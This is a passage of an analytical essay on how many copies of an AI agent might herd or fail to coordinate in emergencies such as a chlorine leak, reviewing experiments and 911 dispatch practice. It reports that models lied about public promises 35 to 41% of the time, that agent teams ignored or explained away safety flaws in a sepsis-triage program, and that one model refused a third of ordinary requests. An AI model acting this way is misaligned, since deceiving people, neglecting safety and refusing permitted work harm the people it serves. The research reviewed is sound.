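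The study was published in *Science Advances* in August 2026. ScienceAlert reported that its agents had no memory, no correct answer to find and no consequences to face. De Marzo told the magazine that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks. De Marzo also said that in later work, whole groups settled into bad choices through conformity alone, and reversing what had caused the shift did not simply return them to their earlier choices. Correcting a false bulletin might likewise fail to stop agents that had begun to follow one another, but this is untested.

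*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had a little more information of their own. The experiment adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among 48 unknown songs in parallel online markets. The new version used 48 newly generated songs, and agents saw only titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song.

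The researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models, using 168,480 agents in total. In one world, 1,440 agents could not see one another's choices. Each of the other 16 worlds had 720 agents, who took turns and saw how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of those 16, the list also put the most recommended songs at the top.

Agents that could not see one another were highly predictable as a group, with two random halves of the group giving each song almost the same share of recommendations. Once agents saw the counts, they moved away from these independent choices, and parallel groups of agents running the same model settled on different favorites. The average shift from independent choices, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was about nine times as large as among people when agents saw only counts, and about four times as large when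 the list also ranked the songs.

Songs that gained an early lead by chance tended to keep it. In ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. People's choices drifted back towards the songs they liked independently in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds that showed download counts, but the models' choices did not do so consistently.

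More capable models generally herded less. In ranked lists, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as far from it. The comparison is approximate because people heard and downloaded the songs, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The agents also gained nothing by choosing well.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reached nearly the opposite result. It repeated a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the traders with four language models: two versions of Claude, a Llama model and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and says what they would do on a good signal and on a bad one.

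The models followed their private signals, buying on good news and selling on bad, in 61% of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97% in another. The professionals did so in 46% and 51%, respectively. Models made the same trade whatever their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

The models were sometimes wrong to ignore the crowd, because earlier trades contain other people's information. In the version where models followed their own signals 97% of the time, joining the crowd would have been the better choice in over a third of decisions, but they never did so. Their written explanations show that they mostly worked out the asset's value from their own signal and ignored the earlier trades. When Hansen and Lee stated in the prompt that following the crowd was now optimal, the models often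 followed it.

### Why the herding results differ

The three experiments differ in how much agents could base their decisions on besides the behavior of others. De Marzo's agents had nothing else. The agents choosing songs had titles, lyrics and an invented taste in music, but no right answer. Each trader had a number to calculate with and a clear aim. The tendency to follow others was strongest in De Marzo's experiment, weaker among the agents choosing songs, and weakest among the traders.

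This explanation also fits two findings about capability that seem to conflict. More capable models were more likely to agree on an arbitrary opinion, but less likely to follow the crowd when judging songs. A more capable model detects a slight majority more reliably when the crowd is its only information, and can make more use of lyrics when it has them to judge.

The trading price is a less likely explanation. A rising price makes it more expensive to join a crowd of buyers, which could discourage herding on its own. But when Hansen and Lee held the price fixed, the models still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions.

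However, length may matter, since a trading round had only eight periods, too few for a small lead to build up as it could over 720 agents choosing songs. The studies also used different models and different people, with finance professionals in the trading study and visitors to a music website in the song study. An experiment with the same models that varied only the strength of agents' own information could settle the question.

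In an emergency, an agent has strong information of its own for some decisions and little for others. An agent that knows its owner is two miles downwind of the chlorine store has strong information about whether to call for help. The same agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar relief funds has little to go on, much like the agents choosing songs, and would probably look at which fund others had picked. Herding is therefore more likely to determine which fund, hotel or volunteer line the agents overload than whether they act at all.

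Acting on one's own information prevents a mass response only if that information differs between agents. Each trader received a separate signal, but 100,000 agents that read the same bulletin all receive the same signal. An agent that ignores the others and acts on the bulletin will still do what its copies do.

### Would different owners make copies diverge?

Real agents have different owners, instructions and histories, and models choose their words partly at random. It seems natural that copies would drift apart.

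Copies of a model can act differently because they choose words partly at random, but the total response of many copies is still predictable. Suppose a bulletin gives each of a city's 100,000 copies a 60% chance of calling 911. Two neighbors' agents will often do different things, but the number of calls will almost certainly fall within 500 of 60,000. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word, had little effect on Hansen and Lee's traders. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 also did not reduce herding in song choices among models that answer without first reasoning step by step.

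Giving agents invented personalities has not done much to make their decisions differ either. Every agent in the song experiment had its own age, gender, country and favorite kinds of music, but the agents still herded. Hansen and Lee tried profiles ranging from a person driven partly by "greed and fear" to an automated financial adviser. The trading results were very similar, and the models' explanations showed that they had not taken their profiles into account. Hansen and Lee note that other researchers have found stronger effects from such profiles, so the effect may depend on the task.

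Ezaki and colleagues warned 50 GPT agents about a crowded road. These agents also had individual histories and different sensitivities to lost time, but nearly all of them took the same road, and they were still crowding it after 100 rounds. Varying the information agents received had a larger effect than varying the agents themselves. In groups of 20, the average trip took 95 minutes when all the agents received the warning, but 65 minutes when five received it and the rest saw plain travel times.

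Copies with different private information still decide alike if they all misread it. Hansen and Lee reversed the usual meaning of two colors, so that red stood for good news and green for bad. All of Claude 3.5's decisions were then wrong, even though the instructions explained the colors and each trader had its own signal. The newer Claude 3.7 avoided this mistake and gave similar results whatever the colors, but a mistake that nobody has found yet would still affect all its copies.

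The most direct way to get copies of a model to choose differently is to give each one a private random number. Chong and colleagues gave every agent such a number, which it could use or ignore. This lowered the correlation between copies of the stronger model in two of three cases, but few choices followed the number. Agents may need to be told to use it, or software may need to draw the number and enforce the resulting choice.

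The objection is strongest where owners' circumstances differ. No experiment here gave agents circumstances as different as those of a family breathing chlorine and a family upwind with its windows shut. If agents check their owners' locations before acting, most of the city's agents may rightly do nothing, while agents with owners downwind act because those owners need help. Differences in standing instructions, spending limits and access to the phone line would make the agents' decisions vary further.

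However, such variety protects against a mass response only if it reaches nearly everyone. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 agents act independently, and the other 10,000 share the same default settings and have a correlation of 0.1 among themselves. If every agent still has a 0.1% chance of calling, the standard deviation of the total is about 100 calls, ten times what it would be if all the agents were independent. Almost all of that variation comes from the 10,000 agents with the same settings. Such a group is plausible because many people never change an app's default settings.

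### No measured value for emergencies

There appears to be no published estimate of *r* for AI agents in an emergency. The value of 0.01 is an assumption, chosen to show how large an effect a small correlation can have.

Researchers have measured these correlations in other tasks. Chong and colleagues measured correlation between copies of a model in a game with two sides. Ross and colleagues measured it between different models in trading scenarios, where about half of a single model's leftover variance was shared with the others. Neither number applies to the chlorine city, because the agents in these studies had to act in every round or scenario, even if only by holding, whereas most agents in the city might never call 911. The song and opinion experiments measured how far groups moved together but did not report *r*.

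Researchers could estimate *r*, the correlation between agents' decisions, in a laboratory. They would write many different bulletins, show each to many instances with realistic owners and instructions, and connect the agents to a simulated phone line. The chance that an agent calls would vary from bulletin to bulletin, and *r* is the variance of that chance divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average chance. Because each bulletin would reach a limited number of agents, the researchers would have to subtract the sampling error from the variance they observe.

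Such a test could detect a strong correlation more easily than it could rule out a weak one. If *r* were only 0.0001, the standard deviation in the city would be about 33 calls instead of 10. But in a test of 500 agents, the same correlation would raise the standard deviation by about 2.5%, which even careful researchers could mistake for chance.

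## Can agents hold back in the right numbers by themselves?

Agents that decide alike would do no harm if each held back often enough for the total response to match the need. Premise 4 is that they don't do this without help. All 100,000 agents in the chlorine city may call 911, or none may, because each leaves the call to another. In theory, a simple random rule avoids both failures. Language models seldom apply it reliably on their own, although several follow it well when someone gives each one a random number.

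### When everyone leaves it to someone else

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students discuss college life over headphones, each alone in a room. One of the voices, a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who believed there was one other listener, and to 31% among those who believed there were four. The usual explanation, which *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* also gives, is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less responsible for acting when more people could act.

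The victim was not necessarily worse off in the larger group. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 84%, almost the same as with a single bystander.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a similar situation as a game in 1985, the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of *N* players gains *U* if at least one of them acts, and acting costs *K*, which is less than *U*. A player who acts gets U − K for certain. A player who stays out gets *U*, unless everyone else stays out too. If each player stays out with probability *q*, the two choices are equally good when K = U × q^(N − 1), which gives

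q = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1))

chance that nobody acts = q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N − 1))

Suppose ten agents detect the same gas leak in an apartment building. A report is worth $100 to every agent's owner, but an agent that makes one costs its owner $10 of time. Each agent then has a 77% chance of not reporting the leak, and there is a 7.7% chance that none of them reports it. With only two agents, that second chance is 1%.

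| Agents | Each stays out | Nobody acts | Average number that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 10% | 2.3 |

The risk that nobody acts levels off at K/U, here 10%. If it rose higher, calling would become worthwhile for each agent again.

The game therefore predicts that in larger groups each player helps less often and it becomes less likely that anyone helps at all. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments with people support the first prediction but typically not the second. In large groups of people, someone seems to help more often than the theory predicts.

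The game predicts few calls, even though calling takes an AI agent almost no effort. In a large group, the average number of players that act is the natural logarithm of U/K, the value of a call divided by the effort of making it. Even if that ratio were a million, only about 14 agents out of 100,000 would call. Agents that played the game as Diekmann described it would be no threat to a 911 center, but real agents may not play it that way.

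Some agents do leave work to others. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers 22,500 interactions in which one of three recent models could either work out an answer itself or go along with a group. The models showed a measurable tendency to leave the work to the group, but all the problems were reasoning tasks and none involved an emergency.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with higher, though simulated, stakes. A project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions described a missed case as fatal but set a cost limit too low to treat nearly everyone who needed it. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases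 than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away a problem they found. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most effective approach was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Each coder was assigned its own part to build, so some of the neglect came from following that assignment. Personal agents in a city have no such assignments, and might take more initiative or less.

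### A lottery without an organizer

Suppose that one call about the chlorine leak is enough. If each of *N* agents calls with probability 4.6/N, independently of the others, the chance that nobody calls is

(1 − 4.6/N)^N ≈ e^(−4.6) ≈ 1%

At least one call is then 99% likely. The center receives 4.6 calls on average, and the chance of more than ten is below 1%. Raising the 99% to 99.9% increases the average to only 6.9 calls. The rule is close to what self-interested agents would do in Diekmann's game if the burden of making a call were a hundredth of the call's value.

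The surplus is proportionally smaller when the need is larger. To be 99% sure of getting at least 50 pickup trucks, the volunteer line would need an average of about 68 offers, or 36% more than it can use. When only one responder is needed, the average surplus is 360%.

The rule assumes that the agents know roughly how many of them there are, decide independently, and all saw the event. The table shows what happens in the city of 100,000 agents when one of these assumptions is false. The rows on correlation again use the beta-binomial model.

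| What goes wrong | Average number of calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 1% |
| Agents think there are 10,000 of them | 46 | practically none |
| Agents think there are 1,000,000 of them | 0.46 | 63% |
| Their choices have a correlation of 0.0001 | 4.6 | 33% |
| Their choices have a correlation of 0.01 | 4.6 | 97% |
| Only one agent saw the event | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

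If the agents underestimate their number tenfold, the center gets about 40 extra calls, but if they overestimate it tenfold, the leak usually goes unreported. An agent that is unsure of the number should therefore guess low.

Correlation does more damage than a wrong guess. With a correlation of 0.01, the average is still 4.6 calls, but they come in about 3% of emergencies, roughly 150 at a time, and no agent calls in the rest. A test of 500 agents would probably miss a correlation of 0.0001, which would still leave a third of emergencies unreported. This happens because each agent calls only once in about 22,000 emergencies, so any shared tendency to call about the same ones leaves most of the others with no caller.

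### Language models as lottery players

Ezaki and colleagues found that language models are poor at making random choices themselves but good at following a random number. In groups of four aiming for one third to take part, three models took part exactly when their private random number was below one third, in all 768 answers. Some models used identification codes instead, which are less dependable because many computer systems begin each code with the time it was created. When the codes were created in the same millisecond, two of the models took part about 94% of the time, nearly three times the target.

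The researchers told agents to take part at random with a probability of one third, independently of the others, but this instruction alone didn't work. With no code or number in the prompt, GPT-6 Sol took part 3% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did.

Models failed the same way when the action was meant to be rare. The researchers told four models to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to a person for review. Without a random number to use, the models sent none of 384. When each request came with a random number, they followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers, but only six of those numbers meant that the request should go to review. A city's lottery would need agents to act on a chance more than 200 times smaller, and no one has tested that.

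Models also differ in whether they use a number without being told to. In the experiment with nine remaining jobs and two servers that could complete eight jobs, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private number without explaining it. The average number of completed jobs rose from 6 to 7.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that choose independently with the same fixed probability can average at most 7.4. The average hardly changed with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

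The gain came from giving the agents different numbers. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol did worse than with no number.

Instructions helped reliably only when they covered every case. A rule that sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server and let the rest choose freely helped Haiku but hurt Luna, because many of Luna's free agents also chose the smaller server. Sol and Haiku followed a complete rule exactly. Telling agents how many competitors they had made no overall difference for Haiku or Luna, so knowing that number is of little use to a model that doesn't turn it into a probability.

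The right amount of randomness also changes as a model spreads. Chong and colleagues calculate this for their game, in which the less crowded side wins. Suppose the weaker agents choose one side 60% of the time, and the stronger ones detect this and take the other side 80% of the time. To keep its advantage, each copy of the stronger model must replace about two thirds of its choices with a coin flip if copies make up half of all players, and about 96% if they make up 90%. A developer that set the rate at launch would have to raise it as the product sold, and would also need to know its competitors' sales if their models behaved the same way.

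### Coin flips against cleverness

Two studies from George Washington University compare agents' own decisions with a lottery. In both, *N* agents decide each round whether to use a resource that overloads if more than *C* of them try. In the lottery, each agent tries with probability *C/N*, so average demand equals capacity.

Neil Johnson's experiment in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* used seven agents running on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each agent's model read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Code outside the model turned that prediction into the agent's probability of trying, based on whether the agent tended to follow its predictions or go against them. In the more sophisticated versions, agents adjusted this tendency based on their results, and in one version they also formed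 groups with similar agents.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the lottery overloaded it least. With room for only one agent, the version with groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, compared with a calculated 26% for the lottery. When there was plenty of room, the learning agents almost never overloaded the resource, whereas a lottery with room for six out of seven agents still does so 34% of the time, when all seven happen to try.

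The comparison makes both the lottery and the agents that formed groups look better than they are. The lottery was calculated from *C* and *N*, which the agents didn't know. When capacity was abundant, the agents that formed groups avoided overload partly by leaving places empty, since typically only three or four tried even when there was room for more. Johnson suggests choosing the type of agent by the ratio of capacity to population, which a city might know for charging stations. A 911 center's capacity after a chlorine leak is small compared with 100,000 agents, so the scarcity result is the relevant one.

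In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Dhwanil Mori and Johnson used larger models and told them the number of agents and the resource's capacity. With four agents and room for two, a group that included models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and 31.25% for the lottery.

The agents were trying to score points, not to prevent overload, and in some versions of the game this goal leads to more overload. With three agents and one place, a group earns the most points when each agent tries with probability one half, which causes overload half the time, compared with 26% for the lottery. But with four agents and two places, the lottery also earns the most points, so the goal does not explain the 72.5%.

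Short personality descriptions had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three with one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, about as often as the lottery, while optimistic agents did so in 89%. But about a quarter of all the agents in the study seldom tried, and their longest stretches without success averaged 73.5 rounds. None of the agent types that Mori and Johnson identified tried at a steady rate near C/N, as in the lottery.

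These groups had three or four members who could not communicate. The comparison of large and small models is weak because personalities and added randomness also varied between runs, and all the models are now old. Newer models do better in pairs. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models on single-round games and told each that its counterpart was the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the standard game-theoretic benchmark in nearly all the two-player games, including those that reward players for making different choices, where several smaller models came close to the worst possible result.

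Success in pairs may not carry over to crowds. When Sinishaw and colleagues put smaller models in teams of two or three, scores fell, and no model beat the benchmark in a game similar to the volunteer's dilemma, where one agent's effort can be enough for everyone. They left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost.

An agent could announce that it will make the call, but this helps only if the others can rely on the announcement. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models made public promises and then played volunteer's dilemmas in groups of three to ten. They lied 35 to 41% of the time, regardless of group size. Those agents played for their own gain, so agents with a standing instruction to help might be more reliable.

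Models can also give when there is no need. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a possible loss. Most models gave about their fair share at every level of risk, including zero. In a city, the same behavior would mean 100,000 donations for an emergency that had already ended, even though it looks generous in a test of cooperation. Rates of volunteering are also a poor measure of success. In the three-player dilemma in *Coopshift* (2026), three volunteers secure the same benefit as one at three times the total cost.

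### What if every copy did this?

An agent that suspects it has many copies can work out which rule it would want every copy in its position to follow, instead of just whether to call. It first identifies the evidence and instructions that the copies share, which define its position. Then it estimates how many copies are in that position, finds the probability of calling that gives the best total result, and uses a private random number to decide whether to call. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*.

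The answer differs from Diekmann's. An agent that chooses a rule for everyone counts the benefit to all *N* owners, so the best chance of staying out satisfies

q^(N − 1) = K/(NU)

For the ten agents and the gas leak, *q* falls from 77% to 60%. The chance that nobody reports the leak falls from 7.7% to 0.6%, but the average number of calls rises from 2.3 to 4. So selfish agents hold back too much in this game.

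Predicting what the others will do is different from looking for a rule that everyone could follow, and it can backfire. When Ezaki and colleagues warned 50 GPT agents that many drivers would switch to the emptier road, 89% of the agents' stated reasons in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. But each agent predicted what the others would do and then chose its own best response, and because they all chose the same response, they crowded onto the same road. If each agent had looked for a rule for all 50, it would have flipped a coin, and the average trip would have taken about 61 minutes instead of 95.

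People who shared the roads with these agents partly corrected the imbalance by taking the road the agents avoided, but there were too few of them to correct it fully. With 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

One objection is that an agent's choice doesn't cause its copies to choose the same. If 99,999 others have already decided, an agent that calls adds only one call. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should choose in this situation. On the causal view, it should consider only what its own act brings about. On the evidential view, its choice is also evidence of what the copies are choosing, so it should pick the act that indicates the best overall outcome. A developer can ignore the dispute, because training or instructing a model causes every copy to follow the same rule. The developer is also more likely than any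 one agent to know how many copies are running.

Experiments give little reason to expect that models will hold back in the right numbers by themselves. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people matched 31% of the time. When different answers earned the reward, the copies did much worse than people, although their written reasoning often included the right strategy, such as choosing something obscure. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results. Telling it to list many valid answers and pick one at random helped.

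Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, contains part of this reasoning. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic notes that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. This is close to asking what would happen if every copy did the same. But the exercise is meant to find one response for every copy to give, and the chlorine leak requires a rule under which only a few copies call.

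Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps by itself. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has not set up ways to handle such reports.

### A lone witness, an owner in danger, a suspected crime

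Reasoning for all copies goes wrong if an agent misjudges who shares its position. An agent that hears a smoke alarm through its owner's microphone may be the only one that knows of the fire. If it applied the city's rule, it would call about once in 22,000 fires. The right rule depends on how many agents have the same evidence, which an agent can estimate fairly well from the evidence's source. A public bulletin, unlike a sound in one apartment, has probably reached thousands of agents.

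Sometimes an agent can't tell how many others saw the same emergency. Suppose a car's camera records a crash at night, and either no other agent saw it or 1,000 did. No single probability of calling works in both cases. If each agent calls with a probability of 99%, a lone witness will almost always call, but 1,000 witnesses will make about 990 calls. A probability of 4.6 in 1,000 reduces that to about five calls, but leaves a lone witness silent more than 99% of the time.

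Random delays can help where calling with a set probability doesn't. Each agent could wait for a random time of up to a minute, check whether anyone has reported the crash, and call only if nobody has. A lone witness would then always call, after 30 seconds on average. If 1,000 agents saw the crash and a report took three seconds to become visible, about 50 would call before the rest saw the first report. With 100,000 agents the number would be about 5,000, so the method suits a crash better than a citywide alert. It also requires somebody to publish the reports. Ezaki and colleagues saw a similar benefit when the nine agents had two rounds instead of one, because they no longer lost any jobs by crowding onto the same server.

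An owner in danger is an easier case in principle. If a man two miles from the plant can't breathe, his agent should call without holding a lottery, because no other agent's call will bring an ambulance to his door. The rule "call if your owner is in danger and can't call" also produces the right number of calls. If 40 people are breathing the gas, 40 agents call, and the center needs every call. Anthropic's constitution likewise has Claude refer people to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business that deployed it.

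The difficulty is recognizing danger. If each of the other 99,960 agents has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that its owner is in danger, they add about 100 calls to the 40 real ones. A single misleading phrase in the bulletin could cause far more agents to make this mistake together. A referral is safer than a call because the owner decides whether to dial, but it doesn't help an unconscious owner.

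Evidence of wrongdoing can reach thousands of instances in two ways. In the first, they all see the same evidence. Suppose 5,000 instances process a chemical company's inspection records and find signs that someone falsified them. One report would be enough, so a lottery to decide which instances report would work well if the evidence were sound. But if the records came from a training exercise, all 5,000 would probably misread them in the same way, so their agreement would give an investigator hardly more reason to believe the claim than a single instance's report.

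In the second case, each instance sees something different. Suppose a model handles a million separate tasks a day and correctly recognizes the ten that involve a serious crime. If it also wrongly sees a crime in one task out of 10,000, it makes about 100 false accusations a day, and 91% of its reports are wrong. A lottery would not lower that share, because it would suppress true and false reports alike. It would also leave real crimes unreported, since no other instance would have seen them. Only better judgment or human review would help.

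A rule against reporting to outsiders prevents the false accusations, but it also applies to every copy, so if the inspection records really are false, none of the 5,000 instances will report them outside the company. The instances can still refuse to process the records and tell whoever assigned the work, but this does little good if that person falsified the records.

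## How dispatch matches responders to a request

Premise 5 is that no dispatcher or other system yet chooses which AI agents respond, or how many. Ambulances and fire crews have a dispatcher who can see all of them and tells each one to go or stay, so a crew that hears about the chlorine leak on the radio doesn't have to guess how many other crews heard the same thing. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. By 1980 they had designed programs that bid for work from other programs, and some of their methods would suit personal agents.

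### From one call to named crews

At 5:40 p.m. a man near the chlorine store calls 911. The call taker asks for his location first, because crews can still set out with only an address if the line drops. The call taker then asks what his callback number is, what happened, and whether anyone is hurt. The call taker types the answers into a computer-aided dispatch system, where a dispatcher can read them before the call ends.

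The next caller reports a yellow-green cloud from a bus stop 150 yards away. If the call taker opened a new incident, the city might send a second set of crews to the same leak. The call taker therefore compares the call's time, place and description with those of open incidents and adds the call to the existing record. A duplicate call can still add useful information, such as that the cloud is drifting towards a school.

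The call taker also asks scripted questions whose answers set the incident's priority. If only one ambulance is free, it goes to someone who can't breathe before someone with a twisted ankle.

The fire department decides in advance what to send to each type of incident. For the leak, this preset response, which many departments call a run card, might list three engines, a ladder truck, a hazardous-materials team, two ambulances and a chief. Because the size of the response depends on the type of incident, a thousand extra calls about the same leak don't bring a thousand extra crews. If the first officer to arrive finds that the leak is worse than reported, they ask for more, and the card lists what to add.

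The computer tracks where each unit is and whether it is free, and recommends the closest suitable ones. The dispatcher then assigns units by name, so Engine 9 doesn't go when only Engine 7 is assigned.

Some of the assigned crews wait at a staging area upwind of the plant until the commander, who supervises everyone at the scene, has a task for them. Meanwhile, the dispatcher checks which districts the crews have left uncovered. If three neighboring stations are empty, the dispatcher moves an engine from the far side of the city to the middle one in case a fire starts nearby.

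Personal agents have almost none of this. They learn from the two-line bulletin that there is a leak, but not what the city needs or who is already on the way.

### Outside help comes on request

No city can afford enough crews for its worst day, so neighboring cities sign mutual aid agreements to send crews when asked. A city can refuse if it needs its crews at home. Some neighbors go further and put their closest engine on each other's run cards, which is called automatic aid. All 50 US states belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which settles in advance who pays, who is liable, and how one state recognizes another's professional licenses.

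A request specifies what kind of help the city wants, where to report and which radio channel to use. A crew that dispatches itself lacks this information, and may find that nobody will pay its costs or cover an injured member. It also leaves its home area with fewer responders than the dispatcher thinks are there.

Fire and police departments therefore discourage even experts from self-dispatching. Cone and colleagues, whom Barron cites, say medical staff who self-dispatch show "purposeful disregard for dispatch and response protocols" just when those protocols matter most.

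The equivalent rule for AI agents would be to offer help only in response to a request, not to news of an emergency. An agent that read about the leak would offer its owner's truck only after the city had asked for trucks. This would prevent most of the surplus offers in the chlorine scenario, but only if the city knows what it lacks and has a way to ask.

### Recognizing reports of the same event

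A call taker can tell by listening that two callers are reporting the same incident, but matching a thousand reports from different agencies and devices requires a common format. In 2025 the National Emergency Number Association, a US standards body, published one called the Emergency Incident Data Object. It has separate parts for the event, the location, the people and vehicles involved, the calls and the responding units. Its shared codes convert one agency's "Code 3" and another's "P1" to numbers on the same scale.

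Ho and Zaslavsky (2026), in *SentinelAI*, describe a system that uses this format. A language model converts call notes and radio transcripts into standard reports. The system then scores each new report against every open incident:

score = w₁ × closeness in time + w₂ × closeness in place + w₃ × similarity of wording

The weights *w* set how much each part counts. The report joins the incident with the highest score if that score reaches a threshold, and otherwise it opens a new incident. The standard does not fix the threshold, so each center must decide how much risk of a false match to accept.

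Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and each part runs from 0 to 1. Two calls come from the same street a few minutes after the first report of the leak, and both score 0.9 for time and 0.9 for place. One caller reports a yellow fog and says her eyes are burning, which scores 0.6 for wording, for a total of 0.81. The other says his father has chest pain, which scores 0.1 for wording, for a total of 0.66. With a threshold of 0.7, the first call joins the leak incident and the second opens its own. At a threshold of 0.6, both join the leak incident, and the father may not get an ambulance of his own. At 0.85, both open new incidents, and the city may send a second set of crews to the chlorine store.

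Ho and Zaslavsky's system links reports but keeps each one as a separate record, so a dispatcher who notices the chest pain later can still find the original call.

Personal agents could make matching harder if they reported their owners' locations instead of the leak's. A thousand reports of one leak would then appear to come from all over the city.

### Overflow calls in New Orleans

New Orleans applies a much simpler form of matching to live callers. Its 911 center gets 20 or more calls about each car crash, director Karl Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. During rush hour, these calls used to delay people with more urgent emergencies, because call takers cannot tell who in the queue is calling about a heart attack.

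The center, run by the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), has used an AI tool for some of these calls since the fall of 2023. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the tool answers only if all the operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. The tool tells callers who say yes that 911 knows about the crash. Those who were in the crash or have something to add stay on the line, and the rest may hang up.

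In the summer of 2026 a Louisiana newspaper reported that AI would answer New Orleans' 911 calls "instead of a human". National outlets picked up the story before the newspaper corrected it, as Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) recounts.

Fasold estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call takers' time a day, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Carbyne, which makes the tool, reports in *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* that the tool handled more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, or about 39 a day, at a center that takes over a thousand emergency calls daily. Carbyne also estimates that handling six calls automatically saves up to 16 minutes. If an event is one call, that comes to about 1.7 hours a day, which is close to Fasold's figure, though both Fasold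 and Carbyne have a stake in the tool.

Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, worries most about AI mistaking two incidents for one. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), he recalls a team treating a badly injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers assumed the call was about the same crash until somebody asked why anyone would report it 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead. New Orleans's yes-or-no question protects against this mistake only if the caller knows that there are two crashes, and a driver who has just seen the second one may mistakenly say yes.

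Wood also fears that AI will miss hidden pleas for help, such as when a victim of domestic violence pretends to order a pizza. In New Orleans that caller would reach a human, because they wouldn't have answered "yes". The criticism applies more to wider uses of AI, and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warns of gradual expansion towards them. Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, rules out using the tool for other kinds of 911 call unless the center can ensure that it works for them.

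The tool has already been used in an emergency it was not designed for. On January 1, 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in a terrorist attack, the tool answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human. The attack was listed as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds, according to Fasold. Under the published rules, the tool should never answer the first call about any incident, so either someone had already reported a crash there by another route or the rules did not work as described. The delay was short, but a wrong category matters because the category determines the preset response.

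A center could ask an AI agent the same yes-or-no question at almost no cost. But the chlorine leak would be harder to handle than a car crash, because it covers far more than a 200-meter circle and many people in the affected area would have emergencies of their own.

### Announce, bid, award

A dispatcher can assign Engine 7 to a call because the dispatch computer already tracks where it is and whether it is free. A city has no such record for 100,000 personal agents, so it would have to ask them. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for programs on a network to ask each other for this kind of information.

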